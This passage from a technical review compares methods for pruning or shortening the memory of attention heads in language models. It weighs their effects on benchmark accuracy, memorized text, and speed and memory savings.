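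Another appendix suggests that every layer lost the same share. It compares the heads that three ranking methods removed from Gemma and reports overlaps of 7/32, 4/32 and 11/32. Removing one of the eight heads in each of 32 layers and averaging the overlap over layers would produce such fractions. In Gemma, a ratio of 12.5% would then mean 32 of 272 heads.

With this ratio, the results before and after removal were as follows. All columns except perplexity are percentages.

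| Model | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | Perplexity (WikiText-2) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8 → 64.1 | 10.21 → 11.27 | 39.2 → 26.3 | 34.8 → 34.1 | 60.5 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67.3 → 66.9 | 7.71 → 11.25 | 49.1 → 44.5 | 36.6 → 32.9 | 70.4 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 → 64.3 | 17.31 → 19.87 | 86.1 → 31.7 | 75.0 → 54.3 | 44.2 → 37.6 |

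No model lost more than 0.7 points on the multiple-choice tests, so the removed heads look redundant by that measure. But Qwen3-4B lost almost two-thirds of its GSM8K score and more than a quarter of its programming score. The damage varied widely between models, and Gemma-3-12B fell only from 71.5% to 66.7% on GSM8K. Summaries of long government reports also got worse, with Gemma-3-4B's word-overlap score falling from 0.270 to 0.140.

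With 25% of heads removed, Llama's multiple-choice average was still 63.1%, but its perplexity had risen from 7.71 to 20.55. This means the typical probability it gave to the correct next word had fallen to little more than a third of its original value. Its score on MMLU, which is included in that average, fell from 65.3% to 52.4%.

Perplexity can't replace the other tests either. Sok and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on Wanda, a pruning method that scores each weight by its size times the size of its inputs. Removing 25% of Llama's heads by the Wanda ranking gave a much better perplexity (10.75) than their own did, but a lower multiple-choice average (57.2%).

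### Why written answers suffer more

The same gap appears when researchers choose which heads to remove by layer position instead of by importance score. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, disabled attention between tokens in the top six layers of Gemma2-9B. The model's average on six multiple-choice tests went from 69.1% to 69.0%, while its GSM8K score fell from 68.3% to 30.0%.

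They attribute the difference partly to the length of the answers. A trivia answer typically ends within 16 tokens, while a GSM8K solution can take 256, and each token is another chance to go wrong. Suppose pruning adds a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at every token. The model would avoid a fatal mistake 85% of the time over 16 tokens, but only 8% of the time over 256. This exaggerates the effect, because real models can recover from some mistakes. Multiple-choice questions are also easier because the model only has to score the right option above a few others.

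The way Sok and colleagues chose heads may have contributed too. They measured attention at the point where the model begins its answer to a multiple-choice question. A head that attends to the start marker at that point could still be active while the model writes out a calculation, just as the Llama head is inactive on encyclopedia articles but active on code. Wu and colleagues found that removing retrieval heads hurt answers with written reasoning much more than immediate answers. Scoring the heads on written solutions and repeating the removal would test this explanation.

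### Pruning and memorized text

A language model can sometimes recite passages from its training data word for word, which raises concerns about privacy and copyright. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (October 2026) examined whether this ability survives the loss of heads that the model doesn't need for ordinary prediction. The researchers fitted gates to GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models with all weights frozen, using Wikipedia text from the WikiText-103 benchmark. They minimized

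$$\max\left(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{intact}} - \log r\right) + \lambda \sum_h \sigma(a_h)$$

Here $a_h$ is the learned number that controls head $h$'s gate, which is fully open if $\sigma(a_h)$ is above 0.5 and fully shut otherwise. The number $r$ is the largest allowed ratio of the pruned model's perplexity to the intact model's. They set it to 1, so the first term is zero whenever the pruned model predicts at least as well as the intact one, and training then only pushes to close more gates. They trained for 1,000 steps, each on a batch of eight sequences, and kept the gates from the step where the pruned model did best relative to the intact one on that step's batch.

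No memorized text went into choosing the heads. To measure recitation, the researchers gave each model 32 tokens from a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly:

| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, chosen heads removed | Perplexity, random heads removed | Recited, intact | Recited, chosen heads removed | Recited, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
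| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |

GPT-2-XL predicted Wikipedia text better with 61% of its heads removed, whereas removing the same number at random ruined its predictions. But much of the improvement probably comes from adapting the model to Wikipedia. The researchers measured perplexity on passages they had not used to fit the gates, which rules out fitting to particular passages but not to the style and subject matter they share. They also picked the gates that improved prediction most. GPT-2's developers had left Wikipedia out of its training data, so some of its heads may help with other kinds of web text but make predictions on Wikipedia worse. The Pythia models had trained on Wikipedia, and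 their perplexity improved by only about 3%, compared with 9% for GPT-2-XL.

Fitting the gates to LAMBADA instead selected fewer heads for removal, and different ones. GPT-2-XL lost 558 heads, and its accuracy at predicting the last word rose from 61.3% to 61.5%. The researchers did not test models pruned for one benchmark on the other, so the 729 heads are redundant for predicting Wikipedia text, but the model may have lost other abilities with them.

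Removing random heads reduced recitation about as much, but choosing the heads carefully lets the model still predict text well. Requiring an exact match over 32 tokens also magnifies small losses in accuracy. A pruned model that got each token right 95% of the time would complete only about 19% of the sequences. And since the test used only sequences that the intact model could recite, the count could only fall, and it would miss any sequence that only the pruned model recites.

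Changes in the models' confidence are better evidence that pruning affects memorized text in particular. On memorized sequences, the gap between the logits of GPT-2-XL's two most likely next tokens fell from 7.68 to 3.86 after pruning, so the first token went from about 2,200 times as probable as the second to about 47 times. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. The remaining heads also put nearly all their attention on a single token less often, and this change was larger for memorized text. The researchers describe the link between these changes as a correlation.

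The recitation counts for GPT-2-XL with random heads removed may be unreliable, because they are identical in the Wikipedia and LAMBADA experiments even though the first removed 729 heads and the second 558. Averages over five random selections would be very unlikely to match exactly.

This kind of pruning also doesn't guarantee privacy. The test used short prompts and one method of generating text, and the researchers note that longer prompts or random sampling might still recover the training data.

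### Rescaling what is left

Some methods try to limit the damage by changing how the model uses the pruned layers. Liu and Liu's method removes only the query and key matrices of the top layers. The heads there can no longer attend to other tokens, but each position still passes its own value through the output matrix. If $x$ is the vector at one position as it enters the attention layer, the layer now adds

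$$\alpha\, W_O W_V\, x$$

to the residual stream, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 for each layer.

The scaling is necessary because attention normally averages value vectors, and an average of differing vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. Averaging four unrelated vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length about 0.5, so a head that passed on a single value unscaled would add a vector about twice as long as usual. The difference is even larger for a head that normally attends to the first token, because its usual output is close to zero.

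Liu and Liu start at the top layer, try values of $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1, keep the one with the lowest perplexity, and move down a layer. For the top eight layers of Llama 3.1-8B, this takes about 80 evaluations. The results, in percent, were:

| Llama 3.1-8B | Average of six multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | Average of five tests with written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.6 | 49.7 | 43.1 |
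| Top eight layers pruned, $\alpha = 1$ | 60.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Top eight layers pruned, $\alpha$ chosen by search | 64.0 | 36.2 | 31.1 |

Choosing $\alpha$ raised the GSM8K score from 1.3% to 36.2% without restoring any heads. A large part of the damage therefore came from what the pruned layers were still adding, not from information they had stopped passing between tokens. This damage resembles the spoofing damage that Li and Janson separated from the loss of information. The search set $\alpha$ to 0.8 for the top layer and to 0.2 or less for the other seven, including three at zero, so rescaling here mostly means removing most or all of the layers' remaining output.

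The position of the pruned layers also matters. With $\alpha = 1$, pruning the bottom eight layers instead of the top eight cut the multiple-choice average to 32.7%. Even the rescaled model did much worse on some tasks, and its score on one code-completion test fell from 68.7 to 14.5.

### Choosing which heads or weights to protect

Another way to limit damage is to avoid removing several heads that can stand in for one another. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, do this for BERT in four steps:

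1. They record each head's attention patterns separately for each answer category, such as positive and negative reviews.
2. They group heads whose patterns distinguish the categories in similar ways.
3. They keep the head with the highest gradient score in each group and remove the others, leaving at least one head in every layer.
4. They fine-tune the pruned model for three passes through the data.

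When the new method pruned BERT-base to about 19% of its heads, the model scored 81.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 84.2% intact. With the same number of heads, Hao and colleagues' attention attribution method scored only 63.5%, but that model was not fine-tuned after pruning. Li and colleagues' fixed-$K$ method, with the weights trained, scored 81.2%. On BERT-large, the fixed-$K$ method scored slightly higher than the new method, 84.5% against 84.0%.

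The comparison doesn't include a model that lost random heads and then had the same fine-tuning. Budhraja and colleagues' earlier results suggest that such a model would be a strong competitor, since BERT scored 83.02% after losing a random half of its heads and retraining. Livertovsky and colleagues got 83.0% with 47% of the heads left. The two set-ups differ, but there is little sign that a complementary choice of heads helps when about half remain. It may matter more when few remain. Livertovsky and colleagues tested only BERT models, so the method's value for generative models is unknown.

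Sheth and colleagues protect important heads without deleting the others. They convert the rise in loss from masking each head, measured on a few hundred reasoning problems, to a factor $I_h$ from 1 to 10. Each weight in the head then gets the score

$$S = |W| \cdot I_h$$

and the method zeroes the lowest-scoring weights in the whole model. A weight of 0.02 in the most important head scores 0.2, so it outlasts a weight of 0.1 in the least important one, which scores 0.1. Weights in feed-forward blocks get the average factor for the heads in their layer.

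Removing 20% of the weights in Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way cut its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 81.1% to 70.8%, while Wanda cut it to 43.9%. Wanda did better on GSM8K, where the model kept a score of 72.1%, compared with 65.4%. With half the weights removed by either method, the model solved at most 2% of the GSM8K problems.

Some of these scores are hard to trust. Mistral-7B scored 55.2% on ARC-Challenge intact, 34.2% with 10% of its weights removed by the new method, and 52.6% with half removed. Some of this variation could come from the scoring, which gives credit only for answers in a fixed format on the last line, even if the model reasons correctly.

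Sheth and colleagues also tried using their ranking to delete whole heads. They report that accuracy dropped sharply once the method wrongly removed a few important ones, but they give no figures.

### Keeping every head but shortening its memory

A head that attends only to the previous token and the start marker may be essential, but it does not use the thousands of tokens in between. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps every head but shortens the memory of most of them. Heads with a full memory can attend to the whole text. The rest store keys and values only for the earliest and most recent tokens, for example the first 64 and the last 256.

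To decide which heads need a full memory, they give each one a gate $g_h$ that mixes its two possible outputs:

$$o^{(h)} = g_h\, o^{(h)}_{\text{full}} + (1 - g_h)\, o^{(h)}_{\text{short}}$$

Training adjusts the gates on the attention heads while the model's weights stay frozen. The training texts are long documents containing ten random sequences of 32 words, which the model has to repeat at the end. The objective penalizes both the sum of the gates and any change in the model's final vectors while it repeats the sequences. After 2,000 steps, heads with high gates keep a full memory and the others get a short one. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary text worked less well, because a model can predict most of the tokens in it from nearby words.

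Llama-2-7B performed about as well as before on most long-text tasks when only 25% of its heads kept a full memory of the text. Llama-3-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, needed 50%. One likely reason is that if a single head needs the whole text, its entire group has to keep the full memory.

On short tasks, halving Llama-3-70B's memory budget lowered its score from 79.38% to 79.35% on MMLU and from 47.9% to 47.1% on a programming test. An older method that uses the same amount of memory but gives every head a short memory cut the programming score to 5.6%. Which heads keep the distant text matters much more than how much text the model stores in total.

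The heads are chosen by literal repetition, which can miss heads that a model needs to draw inferences, as Gema and colleagues found. Xiao and colleagues measure changes in the model's output instead of matching tokens, which should catch more of these heads, but their training task never requires the model to draw an inference.

### When removal saves time or memory

Even deleting heads outright saves little in a recent model. Taking 12.5% of the heads out of Llama 3.1-8B, as Sok and colleagues did, would mean deleting the query and output matrices of four heads in each of 30 layers, about 126 million parameters or 1.6% of the model. The key-value cache would shrink only where every head in a group that shares keys and values was deleted. In OPT-66B, heads don't share keys and values, so deleting 70% of them would shrink the cache by 70%.

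Larger savings come from removing whole layers, skipping attention in some layers, or storing less text:

| Change | Model | Measured saving | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 12.5% of layers, including feed-forward blocks (Sok and colleagues) | Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 7–13% faster, 9–11% fewer parameters | Gemma-3-4B's multiple-choice average falls from 64.8% to 58.9% |
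| Removing 25% of layers (Sok and colleagues) | The same three | 20–25% faster, 18–23% fewer parameters | Llama 3.1-8B's average falls from 67.3% to 39.0% |
| Skipping attention in the top eight layers (Liu and Liu) | Llama 3.1-8B | 4% less time for 1,024 tokens, 17% less for 65,536 | GSM8K falls from 49.7% to 36.2% |
| Short memory for half the key-value heads (Xiao and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | Up to 1.5 times faster generation, 1.67 times less memory | Little change on most tasks |
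| Short memory for three-quarters of the heads (Xiao and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B | Up to 2.18 times faster generation, 2.55 times less memory | Little change on most tasks |

Changes to attention save more compute on long texts because the compute needed to compare every token with every other grows with the square of the text's length, while the compute for the feed-forward blocks grows only in proportion to it. Liu and Liu estimate that attention takes more compute than the feed-forward blocks once the number of tokens exceeds the number of feed-forward neurons per layer, which is about 14,000 in Llama 3.1-8B.

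Short memories also save a larger share of the cache on longer texts. If half the heads keep a full memory and the rest keep 320 tokens, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about half the usual cache, a text of 1,000 tokens needs about two-thirds, and a text of 300 tokens needs all of it. Xiao and colleagues combined this method with storing weights and cached values at lower numerical precision. Llama-3-8B could then handle 3.3 million tokens on one graphics processor, 6.4 times as many as the standard version.

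The pruning method of Sheth and colleagues can zero a fifth of a model's weights, but the zeros are scattered through the matrices, and standard hardware multiplies by them anyway. They note that any speedup depends on better hardware and software support.
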